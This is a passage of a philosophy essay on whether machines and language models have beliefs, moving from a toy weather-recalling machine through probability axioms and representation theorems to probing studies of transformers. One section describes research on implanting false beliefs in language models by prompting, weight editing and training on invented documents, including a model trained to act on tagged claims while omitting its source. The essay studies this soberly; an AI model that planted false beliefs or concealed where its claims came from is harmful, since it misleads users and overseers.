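Clouseau's case is harder to explain in this way, because before his inference he was disposed to suspect the butler on either ground. A dispositionalist can look for other differences, such as which belief Clouseau would mention first, or whether he would hesitate on learning that the hotel had reopened. If there are none, the dispositionalist has to say that there is no fact about which belief Clouseau used in the inference. I think this is tolerable. Cynthia's trip to the fridge for a beer is a similar case.

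The hillside machine shows that separate storage and separate beliefs can come apart. Each of its four chunks has a node of its own, which an engineer could delete. On a dark, windy morning there is even a clear answer to which chunks are at work, since light-calm-sun doesn't fit the cue. But see what happens to its expectation of rain if the engineer deletes dark-wind-sun, the chunk for 10 of the 100 days:

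| Cue | Share of rain with all four chunks | Share without dark-wind-sun |
|---|---|---|
| dark, wind | 30/40 = 0.75 | 30/30 = 1 |
| wind | 30/40 = 0.75 | 30/30 = 1 |
| dark | 30/60 = 0.5 | 30/50 = 0.6 |

The last row matters most because it shows that deleting a record of sunny days gave the machine a new expectation about rain. Rain and sun used to tie after a dark sky alone, and now the machine recalls rain. No single chunk is this expectation, because it depends on all three chunks that begin with dark.

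People's expectations about the weather presumably rest on many memories too. If each belief needed its own stored item, such an expectation would not count as a belief, even in a person who could state it in words. So the machine's lack of a separate item for "it will rain after a dark sky" is a poor reason to deny that it believes this. There are better reasons, such as its failure to take account of the sprinkler.

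### Implanting one belief in a language model

Researchers can now try to remove a single belief from a language model, as Henry's nap did to him, or to add one. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the activity that the tower's name produced, so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activity piece by piece. One of the middle layers was especially important. When they altered that layer to favour "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

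This looks like the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find, but the change worked in only one direction. When given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The researchers seem to have altered a link from the tower to a city rather than a belief about where the tower is.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more thoroughly whether models can take on a new belief. They chose 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as a false report of a recent event, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried to implant each in the model Llama 3.3 70B by three methods:

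- **Prompting:** they asked another model for twenty persuasive instructions and used the most effective.
- **Direct editing:** they changed the weights that seemed to link a subject to a fact about it, with a more recent technique than the one used on the Eiffel Tower.
- **Training on documents:** they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

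They measured what they call the depth of a belief in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance spending. Robustness is whether the belief survives when someone tells the model to doubt it, or when a second model argues against it for four turns. The third measure is whether the model represents the claim internally the same way it represents things it already took to be true. They tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity.

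| Method | Generality | Robustness | Looks true to a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except for absurd claims | Poor | Mostly |
| Direct editing | Poor | Poor | Mostly not |
| Training on documents | Good, except for absurd claims | Good, except for some absurd claims | Mostly |

Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter probe on a smaller model, in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They searched for any single direction in the model's activity that would separate the false claims from everything true. They tested the probe on each claim after training it only on the others. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

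The beliefs that came from documents were hard to change. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), had little effect, and models reversed their position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. Results for the absurd claims were mixed. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but then correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case of belief*, and the label seems right.

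Direct editing, which targeted a separate part of the model, did worst, and the method that left the weights free to change did best. This fits the view that knowledge is spread across the model. It isn't strong evidence, though, because direct editing is designed for simple links like the one between France and Paris, and Slocum and colleagues had to break complicated stories into such links. Models trained on many kinds of document applied the claim much more widely than models trained on paraphrases of one text, although both did about equally well on direct questions. A model may therefore need training on a claim in varied documents before it can use the belief in many settings.

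Another result suggests that a belief can be a separate part. Slocum and colleagues found that a very simple change to the weights was enough to give the model a new belief if they trained for ten times as long. In a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, 2,000 numbers specify a change of this kind, instead of a million. An engineer could store those numbers separately and subtract them later to restore the original model. In that sense the new belief is a separate part. But being able to undo a change doesn't show that the change did only one thing. We could also subtract the first of the 1990 networks from the second and call the result the belief that fish have eggs.

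### What else changes when a model gains a belief

These changes often had more than one effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that the drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results and easily won approval. In an early version of the method, the model brought up the drug when someone asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy or help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem, as did starting each invented document with a marker, which taught the model to bring up the claim mainly when it saw the marker. Even then, the models mentioned their new subjects somewhat more often than before.

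Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a subtler side effect when they asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented river, were real or fictional. Models trained to believe a single false claim had become worse at telling the difference, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hadn't detectably changed. Henry, by contrast, is supposed to lose one belief and keep the rest unchanged.

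Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a tag that contained the claim. They wanted the model to believe any claim placed in the tag, including claims that weren't in its training data. They counted an answer as a success if the model acted on the claim and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. This model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

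Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that networks need massive retraining to learn what a person can learn from one sentence. That objection doesn't apply to a model that can take up a claim from its prompt. The claim is also about as separate as anything could be, since deleting one line removes it. But at least with current methods, models gave up these easily removed beliefs under challenge more often than beliefs they had acquired by training on documents about one claim.

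The way models acquire these beliefs is another reason to be cautious about calling them beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was false and written to deceive a language model. The notice weakened the models' belief in the absurd claims but had little effect on their belief in the plausible ones. When asked, the models could recognize that the documents were untrustworthy. The chimpanzees in Uganda did better than the models when a stone turned out to have made the rattle.

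### Reading beliefs off a network

Chalmers wants researchers to be able to list what an AI system believes, wants and supposes by studying its inner workings. He calls this programme propositional interpretability, and its most ambitious goal is thought logging. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the decision to make that move.

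Chalmers adapts a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson had set a similar problem but allowed only facts about behaviour. In Chalmers's version, we know a network's structure, weights, activity and history, and the relevant facts about its surroundings.

A complete log of a system's beliefs would be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only currently active judgments, the most significant attitudes, or attitudes that match a query. An entry in such a log need not correspond to a separate part of the system. Chalmers says that his programme doesn't require a language of thought, and that networks can have propositional attitudes without being built around them.

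Present methods are better at finding concepts than propositions. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to describe the activity of the model Claude 3 Sonnet using 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognizable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Chalmers thinks there cannot be a unit like this for every proposition. He finds more promise in work by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find names in a model's activity, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. Together the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. If models generally work this way, a proposition can be a distinct state while the model is using it without having been stored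 separately.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that researchers cannot identify beliefs inside a network without also studying what it does in many different settings. They start from four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a representation to be a belief. The representation should tend to be true, cohere with the system's other representations, work the same way across topics, and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede point out that a state could meet these conditions without being a belief. A farmer may plan the day as if it will rain, because wet hay would be a disaster, without believing that it will. Philosophers call this acceptance. It varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to vary only with the evidence. To tell them apart, one has to change the stakes and the evidence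 and see what the farmer does.

The study of implanted claims supports this objection. The standard probe classified prompted claims as true, but the models often abandoned them under pressure. In another test, Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model answered direct questions well but did badly when they asked it to examine its own reasoning. Even the results of their stricter probe needed interpretation. It may have detected some false claims because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, not because of what the model believed.

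But behaviour can also mislead. Sutradhar and Roger gave their model further training that rewarded it for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. They warn that this might have taught it to leave out its source without strengthening its belief in the claim. They therefore checked how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its internal activity while it answered. These words appeared about as rarely for claims in the tag as for true statements, which is some evidence that the model wasn't internally rejecting the claims.

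Chalmers could accept most of this. He thinks what a system's states represent depends partly on the system's effects on its output, and he notes that researchers can find out what a network would do under many conditions. This is therefore a stronger objection to relying on probes alone than to his programme. For the hillside machine, the two approaches coincide, because an engineer who knows the counts, the recall rule and the wiring of the hatch can work out what it would do on any morning. Nobody can do that for a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to watch it in many settings before they can say which of its inner states, if any, are beliefs.

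## Whether a probability distribution over events is a belief

An engineer with access to the hillside machine's counts can estimate the chance of rain as well as predict when the hatch will close. Rain followed 30 of the 40 dark, windy mornings in the machine's memory, so the engineer can give rain a probability of 0.75 on such a day. Many people who build learning machines would call numbers like this the machine's beliefs. Ma and Valton, a philosopher and a machine-learning scientist, say in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) that they couldn't settle whether this is right. The scientist said that people in the field often take beliefs to be probability distributions. The philosopher wondered whether a distribution gives only the structure of a belief and leaves out what the belief is about.

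### Events and their probabilities

Probability theory starts from a list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. On the hillside, the outcomes can be the four sequences in the machine's memory. An event is any set of outcomes. The event of sun contains three of the sequences, and the event of rain contains only dark-wind-rain. Each sequence is either in an event or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 events. If the four sequences are treated as possible worlds, these events are propositions on the possible-worlds account. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl, 2025) follows the usual practice of defining an event as a set of possible worlds.

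A probability distribution gives each event E a number, P(E), in a way that satisfies three axioms:

1. P(E) is never negative.
2. The event that contains every outcome has a probability of 1.
3. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Shares of a total always satisfy these axioms. A number of days can't be negative, and a hundred days out of a hundred is a share of 1. If no day belongs to both A and B, the number of days in either is the sum of the two counts.

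| Event | Sequences in it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | dark-wind-rain | 0.30 |
| No rain | the other three | 0.70 |
| Dark sky | the three that begin with dark | 0.60 |
| Rain unless the air is calm | all except dark-wind-sun | 0.90 |

The machine's memory has no equivalent of "not" or "unless". The engineer can still calculate probabilities for the second and fourth events from the counts as easily as for the others, but the machine never calculates them.

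When someone learns that B has happened, the standard way to update is to condition on it:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For rain given a dark sky, this is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. For rain given a dark sky and wind, it is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The machine's recall rule compares these same shares, because dividing both counts by a hundred does not change their ratio. Recall from a cue therefore amounts to conditioning on the cue and then choosing the most probable completion. The two also match for a light, windy morning. No such day has occurred, so P(B) is 0, the formula is undefined, and the memory returns nothing.

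Assigning probabilities that satisfy the probability axioms does not show that a machine believes anything, because the proportions of red and white balls in a jar of 30 red and 70 white also satisfy them.

It also matters what kind of probability the machine's 0.75 is. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) distinguish three kinds. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether a second coin will have two heads or two tails. After the first toss, the objective probability that the second coin lands heads is either 0 or 1. The evidential probability is ½ for a person who knows the set-up but hasn't seen the first toss, because their evidence supports heads to that degree. The subjective probability is how strongly the person actually expects heads, and it could be anything from 0 to 1. The machine's 0.75 is certainly the share of dark, windy days in its records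 that ended with a rain reading, and it is arguably how far those records support rain. It is disputed whether 0.75 is also how strongly the machine expects rain.

### Wu's probabilities for chunks

Wu also defines a probability distribution, but over the chunks that the model uses to parse a stream. A chunk's probability is its share of all parsed units as the stream's length approaches infinity. That probability need not be the probability of any kind of weather.

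In the stream of 100 days, sun at first makes up 70 of 400 units, or 0.175. After the model joins calm to sun, only 10 of the 340 units are sun on its own, and the share drops to 0.03. After all six rounds, the stream has 200 units, made up of 100 nights and 100 whole days. None of them is sun on its own, so its share is 0, although 70 of the 100 afternoons were sunny. Anyone who read these shares as the model's confidence in sun would conclude that it had learned to expect none. A forecast requires leaving out the nights and adding up the chunks that end in sun, which again gives 70/100.

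Wu also assumes that chunks occur independently, so the probability of a series of chunks is the product of their probabilities. With the nights left out, two dark-wind-rain days in a row would have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Wet days often come in spells, so the real figure is probably higher. If this distribution were the machine's belief, the machine would believe that one wet day makes no difference to the chance of another. But that claim comes from a simplification in Wu's model, and no state of the machine stands for it.

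### Recall that breaks the axioms

Suppose a designer changes the matching rule so that partial matches count. To judge how common an event is, the machine now takes the share of the event's features that each stored sequence has, and averages over the hundred days. Only dark-wind-rain has the feature rain, so "rain" scores 30/100 = 0.30. For "wind and rain", dark-wind-rain has both features and dark-wind-sun has one of the two, so the score is

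(30 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 100 = 0.35.

No probability distribution can give this result. By the third axiom, P(rain) is the sum of P(wind and rain) and P(rain without wind), so it can't be smaller than P(wind and rain). The new rule breaks the axiom because it averages the scores of the two events. Wind scores 0.40 and rain 0.30, so wind and rain together score 0.35, more than rain does.

People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction error. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* reports that 85 per cent of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* gives two explanations for the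 error. One is that people often take a weighted average of the two probabilities. The other is that how often they make the error depends on how well the evidence supports the combined description.

Memory models can produce such averages without any arithmetic on probabilities. *MINERVA-DM* (Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden, 1999) explains many findings about human judgements of likelihood with a model adapted from Douglas Hintzman's theory of memory. In Hintzman's theory, a question activates every stored trace at once, each according to its similarity to the question, and the total activation determines the answer. The model cubes each similarity, so close matches count for much more than partial ones. If the hillside machine cubed its shares, "wind and rain" would score (30 + 10 × ⅛) / 100, or about 0.31, which is still too high.

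*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), which defends a rival theory, points out a weakness in this explanation. An averaging or memory model always rates the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts and less probable than the other. Some people make no error, and others rate the conjunction above both parts, so the model also needs some random variation to account for them.

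Other evidence suggests that people make the error when they combine the probabilities. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience of the separate events. The participants' estimates for conjunctions then followed the true values more closely, but were still too high. Memory aids that supplied the separate probabilities did reduce the overestimates.

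Random errors in recall can make the machine's estimates violate the probability axioms even if the stored counts are perfect. Suppose the machine checks each of its hundred days to see how often dark-wind-rain occurred, and misjudges one day in ten. On average it misses a tenth of the days that fit and includes a tenth of those that don't, which gives 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34. Its average estimates for the other sequences are 0.18, 0.26 and 0.42, so the four averages add up to 1.20 instead of 1. An engineer could fairly say that the memory contains a probability distribution but the machine's answers don't follow it.

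People who answer the Linda problem incorrectly still have beliefs about her, so a believer's degrees of belief need not obey the probability axioms. The jar of balls shows that obeying the axioms isn't enough for belief either. Many philosophers treat the axioms as a standard that degrees of belief ought to meet. But to say that someone falls short of it, we need a way to find out their degrees of belief that doesn't assume they meet it.

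### Measuring degrees of belief by choices

Suppose a walker rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting wet at 3, and the umbrella always keeps the walker dry. Leaving it at home has an expected inconvenience of 3 × P(rain), so carrying it is worthwhile when P(rain) exceeds one third.

| What the walker knows | P(rain) | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | Better choice |
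|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about today | 0.30 | 0.90 | Leave it |
| The sky is dark | 0.50 | 1.50 | Carry it |
| The sky is dark and there is wind | 0.75 | 2.25 | Carry it |

Over the hundred days, never carrying the umbrella would result in a total loss of 90. Carrying it on every dark day would reduce the loss to 60, and carrying it only on days that were both dark and windy would reduce it to 40.

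An observer can also infer probabilities from choices. If the walker takes the umbrella when getting wet costs 2 but leaves it when getting wet costs 1.25, then their degree of belief in rain is between 0.5 and 0.8. But the observer has to know the costs, since different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same choice. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes this as the problem of separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. The restaurant bet described at the start avoided this problem through the assumption that 75 cents matters exactly three quarters as much as a dollar.

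Frank Ramsey found a way to measure both from preferences between gambles. In outline, his method works like this:

1. Find a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral.
2. Offer two gambles. One gives the better of two prizes for heads and the worse for tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone who prefers one prize but has no preference between the gambles believes to degree ½ that the coin will land heads.
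3. Use the coin to measure value. If a prize for certain is exactly as good as a toss between a better prize and a worse one, its value is halfway between theirs. Repeating this step with other prizes produces a scale.
4. To measure belief in rain, offer a prize worth a if it rains and one worth c if it doesn't. Find a certain prize, worth b, that the person likes exactly as much as this gamble. Then b = P × a + (1 − P) × c, so P(rain) = (b − c) / (a − c).

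If the gamble gives the walker a prize worth 10 if it rains and one worth 2 if it doesn't, and the walker would swap it for a certain prize worth 8, the walker's degree of belief in rain is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. The method depends on finding neutral propositions and prizes that are worth the same whatever the weather. A picnic would not work as a prize because it is worth less in the rain. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott considers Ramsey's theorem somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that doesn't need neutral propositions.

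The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. He treated an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and assumed that a person's preferences among acts meet several conditions. The person can rank all acts consistently. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, only the other states affect which one the person prefers. Roughly, how good a consequence is doesn't depend on the state, and which event the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. The person can also divide the possibilities as finely as they like.

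Savage proved that for anyone who meets these conditions there is exactly one probability distribution P, together with a scale of value U, such that the person prefers act f to act g if and only if

the sum of P(s) × U(f(s)) over all states s is greater than the sum of P(s) × U(g(s)).

The scale of value is fixed except for its zero and its unit. Philosophers call this result a representation theorem because it shows that a probability distribution and a scale of value can together represent the person's preferences.

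The hillside machine is far from meeting Savage's conditions. Even with four sequences and two consequences, wet tools and dry tools, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible acts, including one that would wet the tools only on sunny days, but at noon the machine can only close its hatch or leave it open. Its behaviour fits any distribution that makes closing worthwhile only on dark, windy days, so no theorem can derive the figure of 0.75 from it.

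### Describing, encoding and acting on a distribution

The claim that a machine has a probability distribution can mean that a theorist can describe it with one, that the machine encodes one, or that it acts on one. For some simple machines, only some of these are true.

Suppose a designer wires a hatch to close whenever it is dark and windy, without giving it any memory. A theorist could describe this hatch as acting on a probability of rain above one third, if closing it is as inconvenient as carrying an umbrella and wet tools are as bad as a wet walker. But the hatch has no inner state that records how often rain follows anything, whereas the hillside memory keeps counts from which an engineer could recover all sixteen probabilities. The memory therefore encodes the distribution, and it would do so even if the hatch had rusted shut.

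The machine still makes very little use of the distribution when its memory controls the hatch. It closes the hatch if rain has the largest total, which for two completions means a share above one half. Suppose thirty more dark, windy days stay dry. The share of rain falls to 30/70, or about 0.43, so the machine recalls sun and leaves the hatch open, although closing it would still be worthwhile. A better machine would compare the share with a threshold, and lower the threshold when its owner put in more expensive tools. If wet tools cost 5 instead of 3, it would close the hatch at any share above one fifth, with no new evidence about the weather. An experimenter can therefore change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same to test whether a system acts on a probability.

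A system can encode the same distribution in very different ways. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed what engineers call belief networks. As Ma and Valton explain, the nodes in these networks stand for propositions or variables, the links show which depend directly on which, and conditional probabilities give the strength of the dependence. A belief network for the hillside would have one node each for the sky, the air and the afternoon's weather. It would store probabilities of 0.6 for a dark sky, two thirds for wind given a dark sky, and 0.75 for rain given both. Multiplying the three gives 0.30, which the memory stores as a count of 30. Saying that a system has the distribution does not settle which of these formats it uses, and Fodor would want to know more about the format before granting that the system has a belief.

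Ma and Valton take roughly the dispositionalist side. They think a state is a belief because of what it does, just as a device is a hard drive because it stores information, whether on metal platters or memory chips. They count the outputs of programs that estimate risks as "predictive beliefs", because such programs generally act in line with them. This fits a bank's program that refuses a credit card to someone it rates a bad risk. It fits less well with COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. COMPAS gave Brisha Borden a score of 8, but only a judge could act on it. Ma and Valton wouldn't mind much if others preferred to speak of "belief-like states".

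### What the theorems leave open

Suppose a walker's choices do meet all of Savage's conditions. They still don't show that there is a probability distribution in the walker's head. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, an article from 2000, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the axioms, as long as the rule for combining them with values changes too. For example, we could replace each probability P with

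b = 9P + 1,

so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. On a dark, windy day the walker believes in rain to degree 7.75 and in no rain to degree 3.25. These add up to 11, although the degree for certainty is only 10, so they break the third axiom. The rule for umbrellas becomes "carry it when b is more than 4", and the walker makes exactly the same choices as before.

One answer is that only the notation has changed, as when a thermometer shows Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly suggests that the limits of 0 and 1 may just be a convention, since it is hard to say why believing something to degree 7 would be irrational until someone explains what that would mean. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses Zynda's example at length and proposes an account of when two such descriptions are equivalent. Such an account matters a great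 deal to anyone who thinks that degrees of belief are real, because without one it isn't clear what the usual description commits them to.

The notational answer works well for 9P + 1. It also shows why the inside of a system can matter. Choices alone fit both scales equally well, but an engineer who opened up the hillside machine would find counts of 30 and 10 that add up to 40, and nothing that adds up the way the other scale requires.

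Real people create a different problem, because their choices often fit no probability distribution. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). No distribution satisfies both, yet these people obviously have opinions about the urn.

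Philosophers have used representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and values are, and to justify the rules that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms and that people should maximize expected value. Meacham and Weisberg criticize both uses in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If having degrees of belief just meant having preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms, Ellsberg's gamblers, who violate them, would have no degrees of belief. And a theorem about how one could describe a person's preferences doesn't show how strong that person's beliefs are or ought to be.

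Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) went further and imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences. He could still be more confident of some things than of others. A defender of the choice-based view could say that the monk would bet in certain ways if he came to want something, but acquiring desires might also change what he expects. The better reply is that choices are evidence of degrees of belief but not all there is to them. A dispositionalist can accept this, since the monk would be surprised by some events and would answer questions about the weather. A hillside memory with no hatch would do neither, so the case for crediting the monk with degrees of belief doesn't apply to it.

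### Predicting readings and predicting the weather

The outcomes in the hillside distribution are sequences of sensor readings, and "rain" is the reader's label for one of them. The garden sprinkler caused 25 of the 30 rain readings. If its owner had kept running it there on dark, windy afternoons, the sensor would have continued to register rain on three such days in four. The machine's probabilities would then be accurate as predictions of its next reading but badly wrong as predictions of rain. A critic can conclude that the machine only predicts its own inputs and has no belief about the weather.

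People learn about the weather through their senses too, of course, and still manage to have beliefs about it. One difference is that they can consider how a reading came about. Bjorndahl gives an example in which a friend looks at a fair coin and reports how it landed. The listener thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the friend is accurate, a 20 per cent chance that the friend would say "heads" regardless, and a 20 per cent chance that the friend would say "tails" regardless. Each outcome in this distribution combines a side of the coin with a disposition of the friend. When the friend says "heads", three outcomes remain:

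| Coin | Friend | Probability before the report | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Accurate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Heads | Always says "heads" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tails | Always says "heads" | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The listener's degree of belief in heads rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If the listener then learns that the friend always says "heads", the degree of belief falls back to 0.50. The listener has discounted a report because of its source, as the chimpanzees did with the rattle after they saw the stone.

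The hillside machine can't do this because its outcomes contain only readings. A designer could give it outcomes that separate the weather from the reading and include the sprinkler as a possible cause. The machine could then do it by conditioning on its readings. So the objection applies to this particular distribution, not to the idea that a distribution over events can be about the world. Engineers call a distribution over hidden states, given everything observed so far, a "belief state", and researchers test artificial networks for belief states of this kind.

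Even the simple machine might have a belief about something narrower than the weather. It might believe that its sensor will register rain this afternoon, a proposition that could be false. If the machine uses its hatch to keep the tools dry, "the tools are about to get wet" may be a better candidate, since sprinkler water ruins tools just as rain does.

Bjorndahl's example also shows a limit of ordinary probabilities. He defines a more cautious measure, which is the probability, given the report, that its correct interpretation guarantees heads. This is 0.60, because only an accurate friend's word guarantees anything, and the corresponding figure for tails is 0. The two add up to 0.60, and the missing 0.40 covers the cases in which the friend's word is uninformative. The ordinary probabilities of heads and tails always add up to 1, so a person with no evidence about a coin and a person who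 has watched it land heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses may both give heads a probability of ½.

### High probability and full belief

A degree of belief that it will rain, however high, may not be the belief that it will rain. The man with the lottery ticket was 0.9999 confident that it would lose but still regarded the matter as open. Defining full belief as a degree of belief at or above some threshold could let us say that he does believe it will lose, but it makes beliefs hard to combine, and four sequences are enough to show why.

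If the machine believes whatever it gives a probability of at least 0.6, then before it has any cue it believes that the day won't be dark-wind-rain (0.70), dark-wind-sun (0.90), dark-calm-sun (0.80) or light-calm-sun (0.60). So it would believe, of each of the four kinds of day, that today won't be of that kind, while giving a probability of 1 to its being one of them. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. A slightly higher threshold avoids it in the hillside example, but a large enough lottery brings it back. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.9999 of losing.

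Bjorndahl uses a common definition that avoids the paradox, on which an agent believes whatever it gives a probability of 1. This fits ordinary belief badly. Someone whose degree of belief is 1 should be willing to stake a house against a penny, and few parents who believe their child is at school would take that bet. The hillside machine also reaches 1 far too easily, since a single light, sunny day would have given sun a probability of 1 after a light sky. And conditioning can never lower a probability of 1. The machine could give up its certainty only because it also keeps counts, so a wet afternoon after a light morning would change the share of sun from 40/40 to 40/41.

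Another response is to deny that full belief and degrees of belief are two kinds of state. Traditional Bayesians, who model rational thought with probabilities, treat high and low confidence in rain as different attitudes to the same proposition. Buchanan and Dogramaci instead make the degree part of the content believed. They hold that someone with high confidence in rain believes that there is a high chance of rain, and that this is the only kind of belief there is. On this view, the man in the lottery believes that his ticket will very probably lose, and he can believe this while regarding the matter as open.

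Their view helps explain when a degree of belief is mistaken. If 0.75 is only the strength of an attitude, one dry afternoon doesn't show that it was wrong, but a belief that the chance of rain is high can be false. Buchanan and Dogramaci think we should assess such a belief by our own present evidence. An engineer who knows about the sprinkler knows that it really rained on only 5 of the 40 dark, windy days, and so should reject a high estimate as false.

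On this view, a creature without words would have to represent probabilities to be confident of anything, which may seem a lot to require. Buchanan and Dogramaci can weaken the requirement a little. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon, and only one of them is right, though neither has any beliefs about time zones. Similarly, the truth of a belief about the chance of rain depends on evidence, but the belief is not about evidence. It must still be about a chance, and the memory as first described only finds the largest total. The version that compares a share with an adjustable threshold comes closer to having such a belief, because one of its states represents how likely rain is and controls the hatch accordingly.

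Degrees of belief are also hard for Fodor's picture to explain, since a sentence is either in the belief box or out of it. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) defends a Fodor-style theory that explains degrees by people's dispositions to form representations and to take attitudes to them. This makes the theory less independent of dispositionalism than Fodor's original picture.

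One can also treat full belief and degrees of belief as separate states with separate uses. People need degrees of belief to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but they also settle questions so they can stop weighing the alternatives and plan on the answer. The hillside machine has something like both states. Its counts record how the evidence divides, and its recall picks one answer and drops the rest, so that six devices can all prepare for the same afternoon. But the machine would recall rain just as firmly after 21 wet days and 20 dry ones as after 40 wet days and no dry ones. A person would normally leave the question open in the first case, but the machine's recall rule leaves it open only when the totals are exactly equal or nothing matches the cue.

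## What tests on artificial networks show

Unlike the hillside machine, a trained neural network has no list of counts to read, so researchers test whether it holds a probability distribution by studying its internal activity or its answers. Researchers have recently done both, and they usually call what they are looking for "belief".

### Belief states inside a network

A belief state is easiest to look for when researchers have designed the source of the data themselves. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats three steps. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or a 1 at random. Someone who knows this rule but starts watching at an unknown moment has to work out which step comes next. The steps are the hidden states, and the watcher's belief state is a probability for each of them.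 When a symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

new P(j) = sum over all i of P(i) × T(i, j, x), divided by P(x).

Here T(i, j, x) is the chance that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the overall chance of x. A few sequences give these results:

| Symbols so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random symbol is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
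|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next symbol but different belief states. After seeing 0, 1, the watcher knows the symbol after next will be a 0, while after 1, 0 the chance of that is only 1/4. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next symbol would therefore lose information it needs one step later.

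Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network that most language models use, to predict the next symbol from sources like this one. Nothing in the training mentioned hidden states. They then recorded the network's activity after each possible sequence and looked for a matrix W and a list of numbers c such that

b ≈ W × a + c,

where a is the activity after a sequence and b is the correct belief state. W and c have to be the same for every sequence. If they also give nearly the right b for sequences that played no part in choosing them, the activity encodes the belief state in a form that is easy to read off.

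The researchers' first source had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and together the points formed an intricate fractal. The fitted map recovered this pattern from the network's activity, even when the researchers fitted it to only 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each sequence had the wrong one, the best map sent everything to the middle of the triangle. The pattern was therefore not an artefact of the map's flexibility.

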